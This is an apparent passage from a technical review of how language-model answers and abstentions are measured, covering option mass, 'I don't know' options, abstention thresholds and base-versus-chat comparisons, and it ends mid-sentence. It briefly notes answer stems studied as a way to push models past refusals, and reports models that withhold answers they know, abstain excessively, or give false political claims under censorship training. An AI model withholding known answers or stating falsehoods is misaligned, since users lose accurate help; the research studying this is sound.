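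A chat model's opening words may reflect style more than the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 × 10⁻⁷. When the researchers forced the model to start with the less likely tokens, its solutions were correct almost as often.

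A reply can begin with a listed letter that isn't its answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", in which "A" is only an article. A scorer that reads the first token would record A instead of C, and option mass would not reveal the error because "A" is on the list.

Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in a program that uses a language model to grade exam answers. The program reads the letter A as "correct" and B as "incorrect", but its prompt also quotes the exam question with its lettered options and the letter of the right one. With Llama-3-8B as the grader, the researchers reordered the options for 500 answers. The grader made 44 errors when the right option's letter was also the code for the wrong verdict, and one when the right option was C or D. In the 44 cases, the model had apparently given the letter of the right option, and the program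 read it as a verdict.

### The question format changes how often models decline

A model may decline an open-ended question but answer it when given lettered options. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' survey experiment, the models generally refused less often when the instructions were stricter about giving a letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two chat models often declined questions in open-ended form but almost always answered them in lettered form.

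An option mass of 0.99 after a list of letters is therefore poor evidence that the model would answer the same question in ordinary conversation. It is even weaker evidence if the researcher added an answer stem to raise the mass. Cappelletti and colleagues note that safety researchers first studied such stems as a way to get models past their refusals. To estimate how often the model would decline, the researcher has to measure option mass on the original prompt, without the stem, and read some of the replies to see what the remaining probability contains.

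## Experiments that offer "I don't know" as an answer

A model has no listed way to decline a multiple-choice question when every option is an answer. Researchers can add an option such as "I don't know", "Unknown" or "None of the above" and ask the same questions with and without it. They can measure which answer the model ranks highest, and by how much, from the original questions. Adding the option lets them measure how often the model declines when the prompt allows it to. They can then compare the results question by question to see which answers the model replaces with the new option and whether those answers were mostly wrong.

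The comparison can't show how likely the model is to abstain when the option isn't offered, because adding the option changes the prompt and so the probability of every reply. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this change for the word "Unknown", using true-or-false logic problems and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained to follow instructions. Adding "Unknown" to the listed answers raised the word's log-probability by 11.7 nats on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 120,000. A model that often picks "Unknown" when it is listed may therefore almost never write that word otherwise, though it may decline in other words.

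### Confidence before the option, abstention after it

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probability of a model's forced choice predicts abstention. They used 1,000 factual questions with four numbered answers each. In the first phase, the model had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of its choice. In the second, they asked the same questions but let the model reply "5" to abstain.

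Their main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose raw probabilities were too extreme. To correct this, they divided its log-probabilities by 4.1 and rescaled them, so a raw margin of 4.1 nats between two options became 1 nat. They chose the divisor that brought the model's confidence closest to its accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second phase, and its confidence in the first phase helped predict which ones. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other models.

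The prediction was far from exact. Confidence alone scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the same abstention rate for every question, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o also gave up many right answers. Between the first phase and the second, its right answers fell by 53%, from 637 to 300, and its wrong answers fell by 63%, from 363 to 134. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

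The 77% figure probably depends on the prompt. In the second prompt, the researchers warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." With this prompt, the four models in the main analysis abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4%, so the researchers left it out. A forced-choice probability can help rank questions by how likely a given model is to abstain on them, but it doesn't give the model's abstention rate.

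The new option took probability from the other four answers and sometimes changed their order. On 18% of the questions, the answer that GPT-4o chose in the first phase was no longer the most probable of the original four. The forced choice also didn't capture all the information relevant to abstention. When the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, the stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even though it was worse than the calibrated probability at telling right answers from wrong ones.

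### When "Unknown" replaces right answers

Ling and colleagues argue that offering "Unknown" as an option itself causes many abstentions, an effect they call abstention inflation. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with some premises and a conclusion to judge true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell from about 79% to 60%.

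They then took the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without it. The models got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *a* of these problems and guesses on the rest. Then

0.661 = a + (1 − a) / 2

a = 2 × 0.661 − 1 = 0.32

By this estimate, the models could have correctly answered about a third of the problems they declined. Those abstentions count as withholding in the sense used here, because the models gave the right answer under other conditions. "Unknown" was a fair answer to the other two thirds.

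The scores behind this average range from 52.5% to 83.4% across combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" for 69.4% of the problems in one dataset, although it had earlier answered 61.9% of them correctly. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest case against genuine uncertainty. But the 52.5% score comes from this same model and dataset, and it is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If the model would otherwise guess on the problems it declined, "Unknown" is a reasonable choice.

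The models still answered 65.5% of the problems and got 59.5% of all the problems right, so about 91% of their answers were correct. Their accuracy on the declined problems was only 66%, so the option did separate easier problems from harder ones.

"Unknown" is also the correct label in these datasets for a conclusion that the premises neither prove nor disprove. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the explanations cited the problem rather than the model's own ability in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Many of the abstentions may therefore be logical errors, in which a model failed to find a proof and answered as if none existed. The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the correct label.

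The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. They conclude that the presence of an extra option matters more than its meaning. But one model's output described choosing "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". That model had apparently not settled on true or false and used the only remaining option to indicate this, so the result doesn't show that it picked the word merely because it was available.

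An extra option doesn't have this effect on every task. Adding "Unknown" to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. How often GPT-5.4-nano abstained depended heavily on the kind of question. Easier questions can't fully explain the difference, because the model got just 50.6% right on one of these exams and still chose "Unknown" only 5.6% of the time.

### Counting a changed answer as an abstention

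Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, ask each question twice, first with four answer choices and then with "I don't know" added at a random place in the list. If the model gives the same answer both times, they keep it. Otherwise, they count the question as an abstention, even if the model didn't choose "I don't know".

The researchers tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Asked once, the models gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. The method withdrew 20 of these, along with 9 right answers. The researchers' measure of risk, which counts remaining wrong answers and withdrawn right answers equally, fell from 40.25% to 29.44%.

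Very little of the gain came from models choosing "I don't know". Simply adding the option and accepting the reply lowered the error rate by 2.25 points. On one benchmark, a Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different listed answer. The method therefore mostly detects unstable answers. These may be the answers with small margins, since a slight change of prompt can reverse a small margin.

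The experiment doesn't show that "I don't know" caused the changes. Inserting an option moves the options after it to new letters, and Rajput and colleagues found that even an irrelevant option can change the odds between two others. Repeating the test with a meaningless fifth option, or with the four answers in a new order, would show whether the wording of "I don't know" matters.

### When no listed answer is right

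If a model knows that every listed answer is wrong, it should choose "none of the above" or abstain. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with matching problems. Members of two groups rank each other and must be paired so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. When rankings contain ties, stricter versions of this requirement can be impossible to satisfy.

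In one experiment, four leading models chose from a short list of ready-made solutions that sometimes included "none of the above". No model chose that option when the list contained a valid solution, so they weren't drawn to it merely because it was available. But all four chose it too rarely when no solution was valid. Nearly all the wrong choices satisfied a weaker requirement than the one in the prompt. The option still helped, since the models picked invalid solutions more often without it.

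The opposite happened when the models had to construct a solution. Being allowed to report that none existed helped them recognise impossible problems, but it also led them to give up on solvable ones. Giving up made their errors harder to correct. The researchers could respond to a bad matching by telling the model which two people would leave their partners, but they had no matching to criticise when it wrongly reported that no solution existed. Retries barely improved the results on matching problems.

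Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, kept the abstention option in both versions and changed whether the right answer was there. They wrote 194 questions from Arctic research papers. One version of each listed the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Each model answered every version three times:

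| Model | Abstains, right answer listed | Abstains, right answer removed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
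| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by 5.05 points on average, which is small compared with the differences between models. Only the changes for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra remained statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

Ignorance can't fully explain the low numbers. The published scores imply that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the right answer about 57% of the time when it was listed, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. It must have known some of these answers, yet it almost always chose a wrong one when the right one was missing. It may have treated the task as picking the closest option. Judged only by how rarely it abstained, it would seem nearly always sure of its answer.

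No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. The researchers also used only one prompt, and another might have encouraged models like Sol to abstain.

### "Equal" and "depends" in value dilemmas

Questions about values may have no right answer, so a model that declines to choose may be neither ignorant nor evasive. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It compared each model's stated preferences, given when asked to choose between two values in the abstract, with its revealed preferences, inferred from its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. Earlier work had forced a choice in both cases, but this study also let the models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

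The models gave one of these two neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. A forced choice would have recorded a preference every time. The researchers then dropped the neutral answers and used the rest to rank the 16 values. They used a rank correlation to measure how well each model's stated and revealed rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

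For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues think allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removes weak preferences and leaves the ones that guide the model's choices. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

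That last result may reflect a lack of data more than a conflict between models' stated values and their behaviour. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 pairs from which to rank all 16 values. The correlation of 0.7 has a narrower version of the same problem, since its stated ranking includes only the comparisons that the model decided. Reporting the share of neutral answers beside each correlation would show how much of the model's behaviour the correlation covers.

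### When a penalty should make a model abstain

A scoring rule can specify how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero:

p − c + pc > 0

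p(1 + c) > c

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 point therefore requires a probability above 0.5, a penalty of 3 requires 0.75 and a penalty of 9 requires 0.9.

In log-odds, the rule is to answer only when log [p / (1 − p)] > log c. If exactly one of two answers must be right and the two-way share is calibrated, the model should answer only when the size of its margin exceeds log c, which is 1.10 nats for a penalty of 3. Raw margins may need correction. If they were as exaggerated as GPT-4o's in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the threshold would be 4.1 times as high, or about 4.5 nats.

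Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule. The prompt stated a threshold t and gave an abstention t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Answering pays when p is above t, so this is equivalent to a penalty of c = t / (1 − t). Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

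| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Models that followed the rule would have abstained more often as the threshold rose. Without the line, the tested models abstained slightly less often as it rose, and with the line they abstained on nearly every question at every threshold. A rate above 90% leaves little room to rise, but the rates of four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions, also changed by at most 3.4 points.

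Decisions on individual questions were inconsistent too. Moon compared each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds, without the line. On average, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of the questions. For one model, the figure was 40.1%. Either the stated threshold changed the model's estimate of its chance of being right, or its decisions were noisy, because a fixed estimate applied consistently would not produce this pattern.

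To test whether the models had usable information about their own accuracy, Moon then had each model answer every question and judge whether its answer was correct. Moon used the answer key to convert these judgements into probabilities and applied the threshold outside the model. As the threshold rose, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%, while accuracy on those questions rose from 71% to 82% and then 89%. The models therefore had information about their accuracy that they used poorly when deciding for themselves whether to abstain.

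This external method needs questions with known answers, and it didn't always transfer. When its probabilities were calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, it scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than abstaining on every question would have.

In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether they would give it. They scored 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, so they have difficulty applying the threshold as well as judging their own accuracy. However, two of the four model families relied partly on their own judgement instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate how well the models use the threshold.

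GPT-4o followed thresholds better, but it abstained too readily. Kumaran and colleagues told it to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose. But on a question where its measured confidence was 80%, it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%, when it should have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had to reword the prompt for it.

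### Uncertainty or the wording of the prompt?

Both explanations have support, but they account for different things. Uncertainty helps explain which questions a model declines. In Moon's experiment, the models got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer every one. With the "I abstain" line, they answered fewer than one question in ten but got 81% to 84% of those right. Random abstention would not have raised their accuracy.

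The number of abstentions depends much more on the model, the task and the wording. The same line raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no scoring rule, although the questions and the models' knowledge were the same. An abstention rate measured with a listed option is therefore a poor estimate of how many answers a model doesn't know.

To test directly whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activations. They took 25 questions on which its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the lead was small, then calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Adding the difference to its activations cut this rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

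The experiment shows that these activations affect abstention, but it is weaker evidence that they represent confidence in an answer. The researchers had sorted the questions partly by the probability of abstaining, so the difference may also reflect a general tendency to choose "I don't know". Sorting the questions by confidence measured without that option would be a better test.

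## Comparisons of base and chat models

Adding an option changes the prompt and leaves the model as it was. Chat training changes the model itself, and researchers often compare a base model with the chat model built from it to see what the training did to an answer. Suppose they ask both models the same factual question many times and sort the complete replies by meaning, with these invented results:

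| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| False answer | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Third outcome | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Option mass | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Two-way share of the true answer | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Margin | 0.69 nats | 2.08 nats |

The log-probability margin triples, but the chance of getting the true answer falls from 40% to 8%. The true answer becomes 5 times less likely and the false one 20 times less likely, so the odds in favor of the true one rise from 2:1 to 8:1.

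When the chat model gives one of the two answers, it gives the true one 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the base model. But it gives the true answer in only 80 replies out of a thousand, compared with the base model's 400, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chat model is more likely to give the true answer overall. It also gives the false answer only 10 times, compared with 200 for the base model, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid false statements might still prefer the chat model.

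The probability of the true answer is the option mass times the two-way share, so the change in its logarithm has two parts:

log (0.08 / 0.40) = log (0.09 / 0.60) + log (0.889 / 0.667)

−1.61 = −1.90 + 0.29

The margin reflects the small rise in the share and misses the much larger fall in option mass.

The margin can stay the same even if the chat model refuses much more often than the base model. Suppose the base model's margin is 0.69 nats. A chat model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and refusal a probability of 0.97, would have the same margin.

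### What chat training may have changed

A difference between the two models can have several causes, which may act together:

| Cause | Effect on the question about Australia's capital | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed knowledge | The model now ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra" | Ask in many wordings and formats |
| Sharper distribution | "Canberra" was slightly ahead and is now far ahead | See whether margins also grow on questions with no right answer |
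| More abstention | The model refuses or says that it doesn't know | Read complete replies |
| Preamble | The reply opens with "Good question" and names Canberra later | Read complete replies |
| Chat template | The template's markers change the probabilities | Run the chat model with and without the template |

Sharpening alone could explain the larger margin in the example, but not the fall in the true answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.08. If each answer is a single token and training multiplies every logit by 3, the margin triples from 0.69 to 2.08 nats and the order of the tokens stays the same. But this kind of sharpening never lowers the probability of the most probable token. If the base model's remaining 0.40 of probability is spread evenly over 40 tokens, tripling the logits raises the true answer from 0.40 to 0.89. If it all lies on one token, the true answer rises to 0.47.

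Replies that open with a preamble could produce the same numbers if the researcher read the probabilities at the first token. The chat model's 0.91 might then include many replies that go on to name the right city, and the fall to 8% would not be evidence that the model tells the truth less often. The base model's 0.40 might come from different text, such as a description of the capital or the start of another quiz question.

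### The same text, or each model's own format

Researchers can give a base model and a chat model the same raw text, such as an unfinished sentence, so that any difference in their outputs comes from their weights. But people rarely use chat models this way, so the result may not describe how the chat model replies in conversation.

A base model can respond poorly to a chat template. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when they used Gemma's template, so they had to modify the template. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B did not have this problem with Qwen's template.

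The other approach is to test each model in the format that suits it, with an unfinished text for the base model and the chat template for the chat model. But the models then differ in both prompt and training, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

In the number-choice study, Ansari gave the base models two solved examples followed by a line ending in "A:", so that a number would naturally come next. A chat model in its template could begin its reply with anything. Ansari therefore compared the base models with chat models whose replies already began with "Answer: ", to avoid confusing the effect of training with the effect of fixing the answer's position. This answer stem leaves no room for an opening refusal, so the comparison can't show whether training made the model decline more often.

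A model given a stem may still keep writing after its answer. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, the chat version of Mistral 7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 0.797 after the stem. But it almost never stopped after the number, so answers consisting of only a number had a combined probability below 0.00005.

Running the chat model both with and without the template helps separate the effects. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this with six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They read the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU after the stem "Answer:".

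They measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They sorted the probabilities into ten bands and took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. If a model gives a group of answers an average probability of 0.90 and 70% of them are right, that group has a gap of 0.20. These are the averages over the six pairs:

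| Model and format | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no template | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Chat model, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Chat model, template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the increase in calibration error appeared before the researchers added the template, so it came from the weights. The template's effect is less certain because the prompt's instruction also changed slightly. When the researchers instead asked the models whether each answer was true and measured the probability of "true", adding the template increased the error for three models and reduced it for the other three.

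The template also affects how a model rates an answer it is shown. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the models whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and 31.2 points higher for the smaller Gemma model.

### Large margins with nothing to know

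Ansari's study is a good test of sharpening because a request for a random number has no right answer. When the models picked a random number from 1 to 30, the chat model's distribution was less even than the base model's in all 15 pairs. Ansari measured unevenness as the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For Gemma 3 4B, this share rose from 0.135 in the base model to 0.966 in the chat model, almost the maximum possible with 30 numbers.

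The base version of that model gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, and its most likely answer was 5, at 6.0%. After chat training, the probability of 17 was 99.96%. The margin of 17 over 5 rose from −0.67 nats to at least 7.7, even though there was no correct random number to learn. On a factual question, a margin that large would look like firm knowledge.

Sharpening the base model's preferences can't fully explain this result, since it would have favoured 5. Chat training also changed which number was most likely, and the change varied between models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the most likely number changed from 17 to 15, and the probability of 17 fell from 17.8% to 0.04%. Across the 15 pairs of base and chat models, 17 became more likely in ten and less likely in five.

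For the same range, option mass (the total probability of a bare valid number) also varied widely, from 0.211 to nearly 1 in the chat-model tests that Ansari kept for the main analysis. The lowest value came from Qwen3-0.6B without an answer stem, which often opened with "Sure" (probability 0.407) or "Let" (0.192). Gemma 2 2B had an option mass of 0.002 in its template and 0.026 with the stem, so Ansari excluded it.

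In a few cases, base models also put little probability on the answer options, even after two solved examples. Option mass was 0.995 for OLMo 2 7B but 0.341 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.027 for Mistral 7B. Mistral's rescaled distribution was the most even in the study, but it described fewer than 3% of the model's replies, and Ansari excluded that result too.

On questions with right answers, sharper distributions can make a model overconfident. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found overconfidence in most of 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. More accurate models were not clearly better calibrated, since the correlation of −0.21 between accuracy and calibration error could easily be chance.

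An overconfident model may still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If a model always gave its right answers a probability of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8, its probabilities would be poorly calibrated but would separate the two groups perfectly. Plaut and colleagues measured this separation by AUC. It ranged from 0.52 (barely above chance) for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, and was higher for more accurate models. They needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a useful threshold for abstaining.

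These models are old, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that newer ones are still overconfident. The size of a chat model's margin is therefore a poor guide to how likely its answer is to be right until someone has checked the model's margins against known answers. Larger margins may still tend to accompany right answers.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to each question and used another model to group them by meaning, so that differences in phrasing would not make chat models look badly calibrated. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and the tested model's confidence is the share of its replies in the largest group. Base models were reliably well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Chat models were not, nor were base models that wrote out their reasoning first.

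Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to their training. Suppose a model gives its most likely answers 70% of the probability, but they are right only 60% of the time. Lowering their probability would improve the model's predictions of text, which base training rewards, so a model that could easily learn this correction should already have done so. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument. Reinforcement learning rewards other things, such as replies that people like, so it doesn't push the model towards the same correction.

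Benchmarks may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a blind guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

### Facts that a chat model no longer gives

Chat training may also make facts harder to obtain. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes a system entered in a competition where models list every correct answer to a query, such as the countries that border a given country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.684 with the base version of Gemma 3 27B and 0.568 with the chat version.

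The two scores came from different procedures. The base model continued a list of completed examples 64 to 256 times per query, and the researchers kept answers that recurred often enough. The chat model generated answers and evaluated each one separately, and a statistical model then used the results to select the final list.

Khalil and Mourad then ran the completion procedure on both versions of four models. Changing only the weights, from base to chat, produced a drop of 0.085 for each of the two Gemma 3 models, 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and none for Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 3 27B, about three quarters of the original difference thus came from the weights and the rest from the procedure. The results for the other models suggest that the size of the drop depends on how a developer carries out the chat training.

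The score also rewards abstention. Almost a fifth of the queries have no answer, such as a query for the city where a living person died, and any guess on those scores zero while an empty list gets full marks. But the largest gaps between the two Gemma 3 27B systems were on areas of places (0.203) and seating capacities (0.156), which always have an answer, so better abstention can't explain the base model's whole advantage.

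In a smaller test on 100 areas, Khalil and Mourad sampled 8 to 12 replies per question and took the most frequent answer. They also recorded how often the right answer appeared at least once:

| Model | Most frequent answer right, base | Most frequent answer right, chat | Right answer appears, base | Right answer appears, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 95% | 69% |
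| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 90% | 87% |

The base models continued unfinished sentences, and the chat models answered prompts in their chat templates. Giving the chat version of Gemma 3 27B the same kind of unfinished sentence didn't help, since its most frequent answer was then right 58% of the time.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that this model forgot facts. A right answer's absence from a few samples is weak evidence that the model forgot it. An answer with a probability of 0.10 has a 65% chance of appearing in ten independent samples, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a 10% chance. A sharper distribution could therefore keep a right answer that used to come second from appearing in the samples. The fall in the first measure is harder to explain this way, because sharpening tends not to change which answer is most frequent. Something changed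 which areas the Gemma 3 models favoured, but the model might still give the right ones if prompted differently.

The score for each proposed answer was the chat model's probability of "Yes" divided by its combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This score had an AUC of 0.931 for award winners but 0.450, slightly worse than chance, for neighbouring countries.

Other tests give mixed results on whether chat training reduces what a model can do. The chat version was more accurate in all six of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' model pairs. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested knowledge of how traits are distributed in populations, found that chat versions did at least as well as their base models in every model family. But on the grammatical sentence pairs in *UrBLiMP* (2025), an Urdu benchmark, the base versions of three smaller Gemma 3 models did significantly better.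 Chat versions may also be more sensitive to the prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

### Refusal, deflection, falsehood and truth

Chinese developers train their models to censor some political subjects, and the same question about one of these subjects can produce several kinds of reply. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, collected ten replies to each of 90 such questions from two Qwen3 models. The models refused, avoided the question or made false claims, but sometimes told the truth.

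One question was how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions. Qwen3-32B usually replied with falsehoods, such as the claim that the government had always protected these traditions, but occasionally gave accurate information. A margin between one true and one false sentence would miss refusals, changes of subject and answers that leave out the restrictions.

The researchers compared each reply with a list of facts and noted whether the reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted each one. They drew the facts from another language model's replies and had a third model check them, so the list may contain errors. They also chose questions that often produced false answers, preferring those that sometimes produced true ones, so their results don't estimate how often these models lie in general.

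Casademunt and colleagues take the models' occasional true replies as evidence that the models know the facts and that training suppresses them. These replies are better evidence of knowledge than low margins, such as those Sanchez measured for 31 sensitive facts, because the models did produce the true information. But the replies don't establish why the models usually failed to produce it.

The mix of replies also differs between models. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One repeated the party's position, one gave facts, one made up an account and one deflected. Over three generations of one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while scores for how closely replies followed the government's account rose to the top of the scale. Another language model assigned those scores, and Frank found that such judges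 detect political evasion two to three times as often as people do, so the fall in refusals is the firmer result.

A margin can reveal a shift towards an official account that a count of refusals would miss. Suppose an older model gives the true account with probability 0.30, the official one with 0.45 and a refusal with 0.25, and a newer model gives them with probabilities 0.10, 0.90 and 0. The newer model looks more open if we only count refusals, but the margin of the true account over the official one falls from −0.41 to −2.20 nats.

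### Base models that decline

Base models can refuse requests without chat training, because they learn to continue text, and people in ordinary text sometimes turn requests down. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of three models, in a format that marked the speakers. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

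The researchers identified refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some, especially from the base models. They also warn that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's refusal rate considerably.

Recent base models may refuse partly because their training data includes text written by chatbots. Two of the three were released after ChatGPT, when its replies had already spread across the web, and commenters on the post noted that developers now filter training text and add synthetic data. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text written before ChatGPT appeared, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while the chat model derived from it gave long moral explanations.

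According to one comment, Pythia 12B, a base model with public training text, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were claims of not understanding or not being able to help. Base models also learn to refuse from examples. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that two base models responded appropriately to both harmless and unsafe requests after being shown a few sample replies, including one refusal, without the requests that had prompted them.

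Base models may even be more likely than chat models to reject a bad set of answers. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, asked models simple addition questions with two wrong options. One question was "What is 0+0?", with 1 and 4 as the options and an instruction to reply only with A or B. The table shows how often the models either pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum themselves:

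| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% after instruction training, 100% after a further stage of training on feedback |

All of these models have a margin between 1 and 4, including those that would almost never choose either answer. The DeepSeek results show that chat training doesn't always make a model accept bad options, since the second stage of that training more than reversed the effect of the first.

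Góral and colleagues interpret the base models' results as a sign of better judgement, but their measure doesn't distinguish judgement from failure to follow instructions. A base model that ignores "reply only with A or B" and writes the correct sum gets full credit. When the researchers told the models to pick an option even if both were wrong, the base version of Qwen2-Math didn't follow the instruction 95.5% of the time, instead rejecting the options or giving its own answer.

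Instruction-following doesn't fully explain the chat models' results either. In another version of the test, the prompt included a warning that the right answer might not be among the options. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B still chose a wrong option on about 98% of the questions, although it picked the right option 94.5% of the time when it was listed.

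## Ways to measure choice and abstention together

A second measurement alongside the margin would have shown which of Góral and colleagues' models rejected both wrong sums. The measurements that take the least compute reuse the model run that produced the margin, and those that take the most need hundreds of written replies to each question.

### The margin beside the option mass

A researcher who has the log-probabilities of both answers already has the option mass, because

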